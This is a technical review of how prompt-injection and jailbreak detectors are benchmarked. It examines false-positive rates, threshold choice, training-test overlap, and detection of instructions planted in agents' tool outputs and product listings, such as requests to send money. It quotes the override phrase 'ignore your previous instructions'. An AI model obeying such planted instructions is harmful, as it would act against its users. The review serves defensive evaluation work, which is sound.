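| Google Cloud Model Armor | 18.7% | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 10.8% | 8.4% | 2.8% |

The products' ranking and accuracy both depend on the share of inputs that are attacks. GuardionAI ranks first in its own test, but Microsoft would rank first if 1% of inputs were attacks, and Amazon would if 0.1% were. Amazon's product would be right about 45% of the time if 58% of inputs were attacks and 99.6% of the time if 0.1% were. A filter that never flagged anything would be right 42% and 99.9% of the time in the same two cases.

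When most inputs are attacks, a product can get a high F1 just by flagging a lot of them. A filter that flagged every input in GuardionAI's test would have scored an F1 of about 73%, enough for second place. The four products rank the same by F1 as by detection rate alone, and GuardionAI's product flagged harmless inputs 54 times as often as Amazon's. The leaderboard therefore largely compares how readily each product flags text at the setting GuardionAI chose.

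Results from other vendors also suggest that settings matter. Amazon's product, which has adjustable confidence levels, caught 5.7% of attacks in GuardionAI's test, 46.3% in the test by Alice that Johnston summarised, and between 44.8% and 74.1% in NeuralTrust's. Results for Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which gives only a yes-or-no verdict on jailbreaks, varied much less: it caught 27.9%, 27.3% and 33.0% in the same three tests. The three companies used different prompts, so settings may not fully explain the difference.

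Amazon's product missed 94% of the attacks, so none of this makes it the best of the four. At these settings, Microsoft's product clearly beat Google's because it caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. To compare GuardionAI's detector with Microsoft's or Amazon's, a deployer would need to know how many attacks GuardionAI's catches at a false-positive rate of 2.4% (Microsoft's) or 0.3% (Amazon's), but the leaderboard gives results for each product at only one setting.

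The false-positive rates are uncertain. GuardionAI's *ModernGuard-1*, a model card from January 2026, repeats the leaderboard's precision and recall figures under the headings "English" and "Multilingual" but gives different false-positive rates, including 1.9% for Amazon instead of 0.3% and 18.5% for Google instead of 4.7%. The leaderboard is more believable because its columns are consistent with one another, while the card gives Microsoft a miss rate of 8.9% where the leaderboard has 72.1%. If the card's false-positive rates were right, Amazon's product would raise about 19,000 false alarms in the example above, and Microsoft's would have the highest precision.

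### Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate

The remedy is to choose an acceptable false-positive rate, set every detector's threshold to produce it, and compare detection rates. The share of attacks then doesn't affect the ranking, because the detector that catches more attacks at that false-positive rate has higher precision, accuracy and F1 whatever the share.

Jacob and colleagues argued in 2025 that harmless traffic usually far outweighs attacks, especially for a company that screens everything people type into its chatbots. They considered only injections hidden in data, and a person chatting directly with a model has little reason to attack themselves. They doubted that any model provider would want to block 3% of harmless use, roughly the share that the first Prompt Guard blocked at its default threshold. They also wrote that earlier studies had often overlooked the part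 of the curve with few false positives.

They scored about 24,000 texts with each detector, traced the curve and looked for the thresholds that gave false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%. The table shows the results for two of these rates, along with AUC.

| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8 billion parameters | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
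| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.646 | 7.1% | 0.0% |

AUC predicted these results poorly. Prompt Guard had a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but caught fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate and more at 0.1%. A tester therefore has to choose a false positive rate that suits the deployment. If 1,000 of a million requests were attacks, PromptShield would catch 948 and raise about 10,000 false alarms at the 1% rate, or catch 653 and raise about 1,000 at 0.1%.

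PromptShield is the researchers' own detector, and they trained it on data they had collected for the same benchmark. They kept the training and test datasets separate and checked, as far as they could, that the test data did not overlap with the training data of Prompt Guard, ProtectAI and InjecGuard. PromptShield's size also helped. A version with 184 million parameters, built on the same base model as InjecGuard and ProtectAI's detectors, caught 43.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, which is less than half the share the larger version caught but twice InjecGuard's.

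They also picked each threshold using the test data and later acknowledged that they should have used separate data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* picks its thresholds in the same way and notes that this favours the detectors. A deployer has to choose a threshold before the traffic arrives, so the actual false-positive rate may differ from the one they tuned for. When Jacob and colleagues tuned PromptShield to 1% false positives on requests from applications, it flagged 1.6% of ordinary chat messages.

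Some newer studies set thresholds as a deployer would. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) sets a threshold for 1% false positives on one collection of harmless prompts and keeps it for every other type of attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) sets thresholds on one group of prompts and reports the resulting false-positive rate on another. In one of its two set-ups, the first group has only 200 prompts, so a threshold for 1% false positives depends on the two or three harmless prompts with the highest scores.

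Vendors that claim to compare products at matched false-positive rates do not always do so. NeuralTrust claims a lead of 59 percentage points over Microsoft "at matched false-positive rates", but it compares its 92.0% detection at 2.3% false positives with Microsoft's 33.0% at 0.0%. Its claimed 18-point lead over Amazon also compares results at different false-positive rates. NeuralTrust's headline claims omit the threshold. Its full results cover three thresholds, none of which matches either competitor's false-positive rate, and even the strictest, 0.95, produced 2.1% false positives. NeuralTrust acknowledges that it has a "home-field advantage" because it built the test around its own categories of attack.

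### Gate AI's benchmark

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, dealt with thresholds more thoroughly than most vendors. They work for Constellation Network, which sells the Gate AI guardrail, and tested it on 12,111 texts from 16 public datasets. They split the texts into five parts and tested the detector on each part after training it on the other four. They then used a single threshold for all 16 datasets, choosing the one with the highest F1 among those that kept the overall false-positive rate at 1% or less.

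Using a single threshold for all datasets rules out the common practice of tuning a detector separately for each one. Separate tuning improves the published scores, but a deployer cannot do it because live traffic is not divided into labelled datasets.

At this threshold, Gate AI caught 95.4% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 1.0%. At a more lenient threshold, it caught 98.9% with a false positive rate of 4.2%. The lenient threshold has the higher F1 score, 98.7% against 97.4%, but about 73% of the test texts were attacks, so flagging every text would have scored 84.4%. If 1,000 of a million requests were attacks, the lenient threshold would catch 35 more of them and raise about 32,000 more false alarms.

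Goehausen and Sousa compared Gate AI with other products using published results from those products' makers or other researchers. Where a source gave a false-positive rate, they adjusted Gate AI's threshold to produce the same rate on the same dataset. For example, on a dataset from the company deepset, an outside study measured an F1 of 82.3% for Lakera Guard at a false-positive rate of 0.7%. Gate AI's F1 was 88.7% at that rate.

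Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* (2026) advertises a comparison with Lakera "at per-dataset matched FPR across seven public benchmarks". The false-positive rates match on only two of the seven, the deepset dataset and ilion-bench, where Gate AI led by 83.9% to 80.9% at a rate of 29.5%, far above what most deployers would accept. For three others, nobody had published Lakera's false-positive rate, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate AI's to 1%. Gate AI leads on those three by 3.3 to 30.2 percentage points, but Lakera's results may have been measured at a higher or lower false-positive rate.

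The remaining two datasets contain only harmless prompts, so only false-positive rates can be compared. Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 12.4% of NotInject and 17.4% of WildGuard-benign. Goehausen and Sousa's results imply rates of 2.7% and 1.4% for Gate AI, while the company's announcement gives 2.06% and 1.03%. Gate AI's rate is lower on both datasets whichever figures are used, but these rates do not show how many attacks each product would catch at the same false-positive rate.

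Lakera's rates on these two sets are far above the 0.16% on its product page. Goehausen and Sousa say Lakera's advertised range of 0.1% to 0.2% comes from an internal benchmark, with the product calibrated for each customer. That is a competitor's account, but it would explain much of the gap.

Constellation Network published the benchmark on the day it announced Gate AI, and the way it presents the results reflects its commercial interest. In the main comparison with products other than Lakera's, Goehausen and Sousa show a retuned score only if retuning improved Gate AI's result. On 125 texts from BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, retuning raised Gate AI's F1 from 80.2% to 91.9% and turned a 7.8-point deficit into a 3.9-point lead. They chose the new threshold on the same texts they used for scoring, which they admit slightly overstates the result. The announcement lists eight first places,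 three second places and one third place. It describes the other benchmarks as having no comparable rival or being within statistical noise, although Gate AI came fourth on NotInject, fifth on HarmBench and seventh on BIPIA.

Goehausen and Sousa also did not run the competing products in the comparison themselves, so some published results may come from older versions or different samples. Gate AI was trained on other texts from the test datasets, and its competitors may not have been. When the company left each dataset out of training in turn, F1 fell from 97.4% to 94.6%.

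Goehausen and Sousa disclose most of these choices and publish Gate AI's weak results alongside its strong ones. Their method of fixing one threshold and matching false-positive rates is sound, and other testers could use it. Their ranking is weaker evidence, because an outsider would have to run Gate AI and its competitors on the same new texts to confirm it. The company trains the deployed model on additional internal data, and Goehausen and Sousa warn that its results may differ from the published ones.

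## Why benchmark scores fail to predict performance in use

Comparing detectors at the same false-positive rate is fairer, but the result still depends on the test data. At a 1% false-positive rate, Meta's first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks in Meta's own test and 12.8% in the PromptShield comparison. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) found that it caught 86.9% of jailbreaks from 2023, most of which people had shared online. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, October 2026) reports three more results for Prompt Guard at the same false-positive rate: 36.0%, 9.5% and 2.9%.

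Three separate faults in test data can make a score a poor guide to performance in use:

- The detector trained on the test data, or on data that somebody made in the same way.
- The labels are wrong, or they count as attacks things that the detector's developer never meant it to find.
- The test texts do not look like the texts that the detector will screen.

Each fault can produce a high score on one dataset and a low score on another, so a drop in the score does not identify the cause. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten openly available harmful-content classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. The accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. For some classifiers, a change in the proportion of harmless prompts explains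 part of the drop. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless but only 7% of the new ones were, so the accuracy of a filter that never flagged anything would have fallen from 38% to 7%. This change doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's result, because Young's other figures imply that the model caught about nine in ten of the harmful public prompts and only about a third of the harmful new ones.

Young suspects that developers trained on the public prompts but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style, since many present a harmful request as ordinary business. Some labels are debatable too. In one example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to access the company's vendor database. Young labels this an attack, but many companies would want their chatbot to answer it.

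### Poor labels

HiddenLayer, a security company that sells a prompt-injection detector, reviewed twelve public datasets and recommended four of them. Its objections to the others are specific:

- HackAPrompt has 602,000 prompts from a hacking competition and no labels. Many of the prompts only try to make a model print "I have been PWNED", so a tester who relies on them learns how well a product detects that phrase.
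- Another dataset combines 535,000 prompts from several sources, and some of those it labels harmless are not.
- Mosscap, with 280,000 prompts from a game run by Lakera, mixes malicious and harmless prompts without labelling them and contains many repeats.
- The deepset dataset has 662 prompts, and its attacks mostly try to draw politically biased statements from a model.

Mozilla.ai's test, in which Prompt Guard had a low F1, and Constellation Network's comparison of Gate AI with Lakera Guard both used the deepset data. A request for a biased opinion may not count as an attack under Meta's definition, in which case Prompt Guard is right to let it through.

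HiddenLayer has a commercial reason to criticise free tests, and it ends the review by offering its own datasets and testing services. To check its opinions, it sent samples from four datasets to three language models and counted how often the models refused. They refused HackAPrompt prompts much less often than attacks from two of the recommended datasets. This is weak evidence because, as HiddenLayer explains, the most dangerous attacks are those that a model obeys. The defects it reports are more convincing, since anyone can check them in the datasets.

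Researchers with no product to sell found similar problems. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 distinct prompts that the JailbreakHub collection had labelled as jailbreaks. Only 938 were general-purpose jailbreaks, which a user could combine with any harmful request. Another 1,036 were mostly long role-play stories meant to produce explicit content. Piet and colleagues used a narrow definition, and JailbreakHub's creators did not design the collection for testing detectors. But a tester who used the labels unchanged would have measured something quite different from how well a detector catches general-purpose jailbreaks.

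They also found attacks among supposedly harmless data. From about 19,700 real chatbot requests, they examined 1,200 that had led to toxic answers and found 54 jailbreaks. If they had left these labelled as harmless, a perfect detector would have flagged all 54 and appeared to have a false-positive rate of 0.27%. That is higher than the 0.16% Lakera advertises, so a tester cannot verify a rate that low without checking the texts labelled harmless by hand.

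A dataset that puts several kinds of attack under one heading can mislead even when its labels are correct. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) grouped public test data by type and ran several released detectors on it. The second version of ProtectAI's detector caught all the attempts to extract a password, 73.6% of jailbreaks, 8.0% of indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests. A tester could get almost any detection rate for this product by changing the proportions of each type. The zero may not be a failure, because ProtectAI built the detector to find injections. The 100% may also be misleading, because every password prompt came with the same system prompt about guarding a secret, and the detector may have reacted to that text instead of the attack.

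### Training and testing on the same sources

Researchers commonly split each dataset into a training part and a test part, which can inflate the score even if no text appears in both. If every email in the dataset is harmless and every role-play prompt is an attack, a detector can do well on the test part by recognising the type of document.

Fomin measured this effect using about 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets, in a study that appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. The detectors were probes, simple classifiers that read the internal values of a language model as it processes a text. Fomin first trained and tested them on different texts from the same datasets, then left out one dataset at a time, training the probes on the others and testing them on the one left out.

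For probes on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. On three other models it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The loss varied widely between datasets, as these accuracy figures for the Llama probe show:

| Dataset | Rest of the dataset used in training | Whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
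| Enron emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little, but the larger ones are hard to explain by sampling. The Jayavibhav probe misclassified about one text in 18 when it had trained on other texts from the same dataset, and almost one in three when it had not.

Fomin also trained a classifier on the same internal values to identify which dataset a text came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets in the main analysis (after merging two similar ones) contained only attacks or only harmless texts, so a detector could classify their texts correctly just by recognising the dataset. But the gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of text, so single-class datasets cannot fully explain it. Removing 14 features that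 looked like shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard corrections also failed to close it.

These figures are for probes that Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained for the study. Commercial detectors may lose more or less. Gate AI's F1 fell only 2.8 points when Constellation Network ran the same kind of test, but a fall in F1 is not directly comparable with a fall in AUC. Leaving out a dataset also underestimates the loss in real use if the remaining datasets were made by similar methods.

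In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) made a similar comparison between familiar and unfamiliar data. They trained their own detectors on 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested them on 149 other prompts from those datasets and on three other collections. They also ran LLM Guard's prompt-injection scanner, which uses the second version of ProtectAI's model. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught at a 5% false-positive rate. RoBERTa is a small language model they fine-tuned, and the word-frequency model only counts words and pairs of words.

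| Test data | RoBERTa | Word-frequency model | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 95.7% | 62.5% | 27.4% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 58.3% | 27.8% | 20.6% |
| Injections and NotInject | 34.8% | 54.5% | 0.3% |
| Qualifire injections and harmless prompts | 30.8% | 15.5% | 33.3% |

RoBERTa caught almost every attack from the familiar sources and less than a third of those in Qualifire. But the first row was familiar only to the detectors that Akinrele and Gowda trained. LLM Guard was not one of them, so its results show how its performance varies between datasets, but not how much it drops on unfamiliar data. The first two rows also include many plainly harmful requests, and Fomin found that the same ProtectAI detector ignores such requests.

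LLM Guard did worst on the third row, where the harmless texts come from NotInject and contain words common in attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate it caught no injections, because too many harmless texts scored as high as the injections. On Qualifire, which has more conventional injections, it beat the other two detectors. A vendor could quote the Qualifire result accurately and still mislead a deployer whose users often write about security.

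The word-frequency model did best on the third row, ahead of a far more capable language model. Akinrele and Gowda think the vocabulary of those datasets made the attacks easy to separate from harmless texts, and the word-frequency model's poor results on Qualifire support this explanation. The attacks and harmless texts in the third row came from different collections, so differences in wording between the collections could help a detector even if those differences have nothing to do with attacks.

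### Detection in agents' tool outputs

An agent's tool outputs look very different from the prompts in most public datasets. The outputs are often lists, database records or short confirmations, and an attack may take up one field in a long record. Liu tested whether a benchmark score predicts how well a detector handles tool outputs.

The study covered fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, including models from Meta and ProtectAI. It also covered two general-purpose language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, acting as judges that received the user's request with each tool output.

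Liu collected harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline. Both benchmarks include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model or any attacks and recorded what the tools returned, which produced 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Nobody had to judge whether the outputs were harmless, because no attacker had touched the data.

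To create attacks in AgentDojo, Liu inserted the benchmark's malicious instructions into its data, repeated the tool calls from the clean run, and counted any output that changed as injected. The main AgentDojo test had 585 harmless outputs and 432 injected ones. τ-bench has no built-in attacks, so Liu added instructions from another collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which a seller on a real marketplace could write. This gave 584 injected outputs.

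Comparing each output with the clean run avoids an error in Liu's first labelling method, which searched each output for the exact text of the attack. AgentDojo rearranges long text when it formats its data, so the method missed every output containing one common type of attack and labelled them all harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those outputs would have appeared to raise false alarms.

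The third test used BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code with instructions inserted into them. It had 1,200 harmless texts and 2,435 injected ones. Liu set each detector's threshold separately on each benchmark to produce 1% false positives. These are some of the detection rates:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
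| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen judge | 14.9% | 57.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. In November 2025 Mozilla.ai concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard was effective against indirect injection. Anyone who relied on that conclusion to protect an agent like those in AgentDojo would have chosen one of the weakest detectors in the study for that use.

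Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put every pair of detectors in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01, so knowing which of two detectors did better on one benchmark did not help predict which did better on the other. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 0.28, meaning they agreed on about 64% of pairs. With only fifteen detectors, Liu could not rule out that this correlation was due to chance, but the results do not rule out a moderate relationship either.

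False-positive rates were more predictable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks when each detector used its default threshold. But false-positive rates on ordinary text were poor predictors of those on agent benchmarks. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of harmless outputs from AgentDojo and 66.9% from τ-bench. If one flagged output stops a task, this detector would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo tasks with no attacker present. Another detector, PIGuard, gave the message "Password updated" the highest possible injection score.

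Formatting caused some of these errors. AgentDojo labels each item in its data with a field name. When Liu removed only these names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and its detection rate at the default threshold barely changed. Sheltron accepts a tag that identifies a text's source, and tagging τ-bench data as a tool result instead of "other" reduced Sheltron's false-positive rate from 85.6% to 4.4%. PIGuard remained unsuitable for AgentDojo even without the field names, catching only 3.0% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

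#### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could search it for text from the benchmarks. The data contained 1,116 labelled inputs from BIPIA, including complete emails and tables with and without attacks. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's data included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the training half and none from the test half.

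PIGuard's developers had therefore followed the usual practice of keeping training and test attacks separate, and the 95.1% comes only from the test half. When Liu included the training half as well, the rate rose only to 97.9%, so memorising individual attacks explains little of the score. The detector still had an advantage, because the training and test attacks came from the same benchmark, were similar to each other and appeared in similar emails, tables and code.

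PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. Liu could therefore test whether training on an attack's wording helped PIGuard detect it inside a tool output. In the τ-bench data, PIGuard detected 52.1% of outputs containing an attack from its training data and 55.8% of outputs containing one of the nine others. Training on the wording gave no visible benefit. A large effect would probably have shown, but nine attacks are too few to rule out a small one.

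Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks, although Liu found no text from any of the benchmarks' attacks in the five relevant datasets that its developers had used. Those datasets did contain instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that detectors work on texts similar in form to their training data, whether or not that data included the same attacks.

The evidence for this is good for PIGuard and weaker for the rest. Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs published enough data to check, and the search could find exact copies but not paraphrases. Other results fit this explanation less well. Sheltron trained on agent data and caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks, while Prismor trained on ordinary prompts and caught 72.2%. Liu attributes Prismor's result to AgentDojo's use of blunt phrases, such as "ignore your previous instructions", that also appear in direct injections.

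The benchmarks also differ in what they count as an attack. Every AgentDojo attack is a request for the agent to take an action, such as sending money. Some BIPIA attacks are only requests for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of those, the next best detector caught 39%, and every other method caught 20% or less. The two judges had instructions to check for unrequested actions and tasks and to pass ordinary requests between people. Different instructions might have raised their BIPIA scores, possibly with more false alarms. Low BIPIA scores may partly reflect a disagreement about what a detector should flag.

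Liu's attacks came from fixed lists, so the detection rates are upper limits for an attacker who adapts to the detector. Both agent environments were simulations with tidier data than real web pages or business systems, and Liu chose where to put the τ-bench attacks. The study showed that a detector can rank first on one benchmark and fail on another, but it excluded closed commercial services such as Lakera Guard and Microsoft's Prompt Shields and did not measure how often this happens with the products most large companies buy.

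Deployers can use the method on their own agents, though. They can run a set of normal tasks on clean test data, record the tool outputs and count how many the detector flags. This needs no attack data or hand labelling, and it gives a false-positive rate for their own application. Measuring the detection rate takes more work, because they also have to decide where an attacker could insert text and what the attacker would want.

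### Whether retraining makes old benchmarks too pessimistic

An old benchmark may make a current product look better than it is, because the vendor has had time to train on the benchmark's attacks. HiddenLayer warns that such training artificially raises detection rates. Vendors can fairly object to old test results, however, because they say they retrain their detectors constantly, and a test of last year's version may understate how well this year's works.

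Liu tested successive versions of three detectors, which gives some evidence of how updates affect performance. Detection rates are again given at a 1% false-positive rate, and false-positive rates are given at the default threshold.

| Detector | Detection, BIPIA | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 36.0% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 31.9% | 4.8% |
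| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 3.5% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 30.1% | 66.9% |
| Sentinel | 4.6% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Meta's update supports the vendors' argument. Its predecessor's results would seriously understate Prompt Guard 2's performance on both agent benchmarks, although the new version did worse on BIPIA. ProtectAI's update made its detector much worse on tool outputs, where it raised many more false alarms and caught no more attacks on AgentDojo. Sentinel's update cut its detection rate by two-thirds on AgentDojo but tripled it on τ-bench. A new version is a reason to repeat a test, but deployers cannot assume that the result will improve.

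Piet and colleagues tested retraining more directly, using jailbreaks and harmless requests from ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They then retrained it every week, using its own classifications as labels for the new data. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and the unchanged one caught 95.8%.

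Retraining can work very well when attacks change slowly, even without people to label the new data. It worked much less well against new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested a continuously retrained detector on two automated attack methods that were absent from its training data, AutoDAN and GCG. The detector caught 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the GCG prompts that succeeded in producing harmful answers.

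The main result probably also overstates the benefit of retraining. Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks from 76 templates, which they sampled repeatedly according to popularity and combined with different harmful requests. A detector retrained each week would therefore often have already seen the next week's templates. A vendor with many customers may see new attacks sooner than an academic team, but it can train only on those it notices and labels correctly.

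Vendors could measure how accurate their own products are on new inputs by testing each version on attacks and harmless texts collected after that version's training data ends. A company that runs a hosted detector can record when each request arrives, whereas Piet and colleagues had to reconstruct the dates of their jailbreaks from archived web pages.

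## What false alarms cost a deployer

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the deployer's application does with flagged text. If a chatbot blocks the text, a customer whose ordinary question was flagged gets a refusal. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* advises deployers not to let a possible attacker know that the guardrail detected anything, and to offer people with legitimate requests a clear way forward. Doing both is hard because the application gets the same verdict for the attacker and the customer. A customer who gets a vague refusal won't know that rephrasing the question might help.

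A false alarm can leave an agent's job half done. In one simulated task from *Passing the Test You Trained On*, a banking agent has to change a password and pay a bill, and the detector PIGuard flags the bank's confirmation of the new password. An application that stops at the first flag could leave the user with a new password and an unpaid bill. If the application only discards the flagged text, the agent doesn't receive the confirmation and may try to change the password again.

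If the application sends alerts to staff, false alarms take up their time. Suppose a company screens 100,000 harmless requests a day and a reviewer spends two minutes on each alert. At a false-positive rate of 1%, reviewing false alarms would take 33 hours a day, or about four full-time reviewers. At 0.16%, it would take a little over five hours. Lakera (2025) reports that tuning its product to each application reduced "noise" by up to 90% within three weeks, but it does not give the number of alerts before the change or the time customers spent on them.

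Reviewers who see too many false alarms may stop reading alerts. Goehausen and Sousa set their limit for Gate AI at 1%. They say that above roughly that rate, users report alert fatigue and start to ignore or bypass a detector, but they cite no source. A percentage alone also doesn't show how many alerts reviewers will face, since 1% of a thousand requests is ten alerts and 1% of a million is 10,000.

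Lakera compares its own false-alarm rates of 0.1% to 0.2% with about 20% for traditional tools that scan source code for vulnerabilities. It does not define either figure, and the natural measure for a code scanner is the share of its alerts that are false. By that measure, a guardrail that flags 0.16% of harmless requests and detects 90% of attacks would have a rate of 64% if one request in 1,000 were an attack.

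Deployers can reduce false alarms by weakening the guardrail. Check Point's *Configuring policies in SaaS AI Guardrails* tells customers with a high false-positive rate to switch to Detect mode, which stops blocking, then find the setting or detector responsible, correct it and switch back. An application that relies on the product's verdict is unprotected in the meantime, because Detect mode reports every text as unflagged. Customers can also put the exact wording of a harmless text on an allow list. This works for a fixed template but not for a question that users phrase differently. Check Point recommends it only as a temporary measure because it can open security loopholes.

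### Over-defence and the NotInject test

Words such as "ignore" are common in prompt injections, so a detector can do well in training by reacting to the word instead of the request. It will then flag a programmer who asks whether to ignore a code warning. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the NotInject dataset to measure this over-defence.

Li and Liu first ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed words that had no particular connection with attacks. Three people with security expertise then scored the rest from 1 to 5, and Li and Liu kept words that averaged above 3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these trigger words, and Li and Liu checked them all by hand. The sentences cover everyday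 questions, technical queries and fiction, and some are not in English.

The table shows results for NotInject and three other collections. The first three numeric columns are false-positive rates, and the last two are detection rates. PINT is Lakera's private benchmark, and BIPIA consists of indirect injections.

| Detector | NotInject | WildGuard, harmless prompts | PINT, harmless inputs | PINT, attacks caught | BIPIA, attacks caught |
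|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's first Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 93.3% | 53.1% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 49.0% | 82.9% | 98.3% | 84.7% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 49.1% | 81.6% | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 24.8% | 2.8% | 88.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 15.8% | 2.7% | 92.2% | 66.0% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 23.9% | 4.6% | 86.4% | 68.3% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 17.4% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 12.0% |
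| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 16.9% | 39.7% |

The effect of trigger words is clearest in ProtectAI's detector. It flagged 2.8% of the harmless inputs in PINT but 43.4% of the NotInject sentences. Its rate on NotInject rose from 23.9% with one trigger word to 54.0% with three. The Deepset and Fmops detectors also flagged most harmless inputs in PINT, so trigger words explain less of their false alarms.

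Li and Liu compare the NotInject scores with 50%, which they describe as random guessing. Every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a filter that never flagged anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 nearly did, with one false alarm in 339 sentences, but it caught only 16.9% of the attacks in PINT. It is a harmful-content classifier, so it does not check for attempts to override instructions.

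The development of InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own detector, shows why over-defence is hard to remove. They added attack examples in 17 formats, such as emails and spreadsheets, to its training data. The average detection rate rose from 70.2% to 76.0%, but the false-positive rate on NotInject also rose, from 24.8% to 35.7%. A vendor that retrains its detector on new attacks can likewise raise its false-positive rate without noticing, unless it also tests the detector on harmless text.

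To correct the problem, Li and Liu fed the detector every word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it flagged. They then used GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences containing those fragments and retrained the detector with the sentences included. False positives on NotInject fell to 12.7%, and detection rose slightly to 77.4%. With 2,000 sentences, false positives fell to 7.4%, but detection dropped to 71.1%.

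NotInject probably favours InjecGuard, because Li and Liu used the same model and the same kind of instructions to write the benchmark's test sentences and the detector's training sentences. InjecGuard's weaker results on WildGuard support this. The developers later renamed InjecGuard to PIGuard, according to the *PIGuard* model page, so this is the detector that flagged the password confirmation. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs in the AgentDojo simulation, so the correction for trigger words did not carry over to text of a very different form.

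Newer harmful-content classifiers do well on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma and LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences. Granite did worst, with a false-positive rate that rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three. NotInject has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained recent detectors on it. Li and Liu also warn that NotInject may understate over-defence in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

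### The different false-positive rates of Lakera Guard

Lakera advertises a false-positive rate of 0.16% for Lakera Guard. Constellation Network, comparing Lakera Guard with Gate AI, reports much higher rates of 12.4% on NotInject and 17.4% on WildGuard's harmless prompts, and credits them to "independent academic papers". The citations in Goehausen and Sousa show that both rates come from one paper, by Li and Liu. Li and Liu compared Lakera Guard with their own detector, but Lakera Guard had the lower false-positive rate on both datasets, so there is no sign that they biased the comparison against it.

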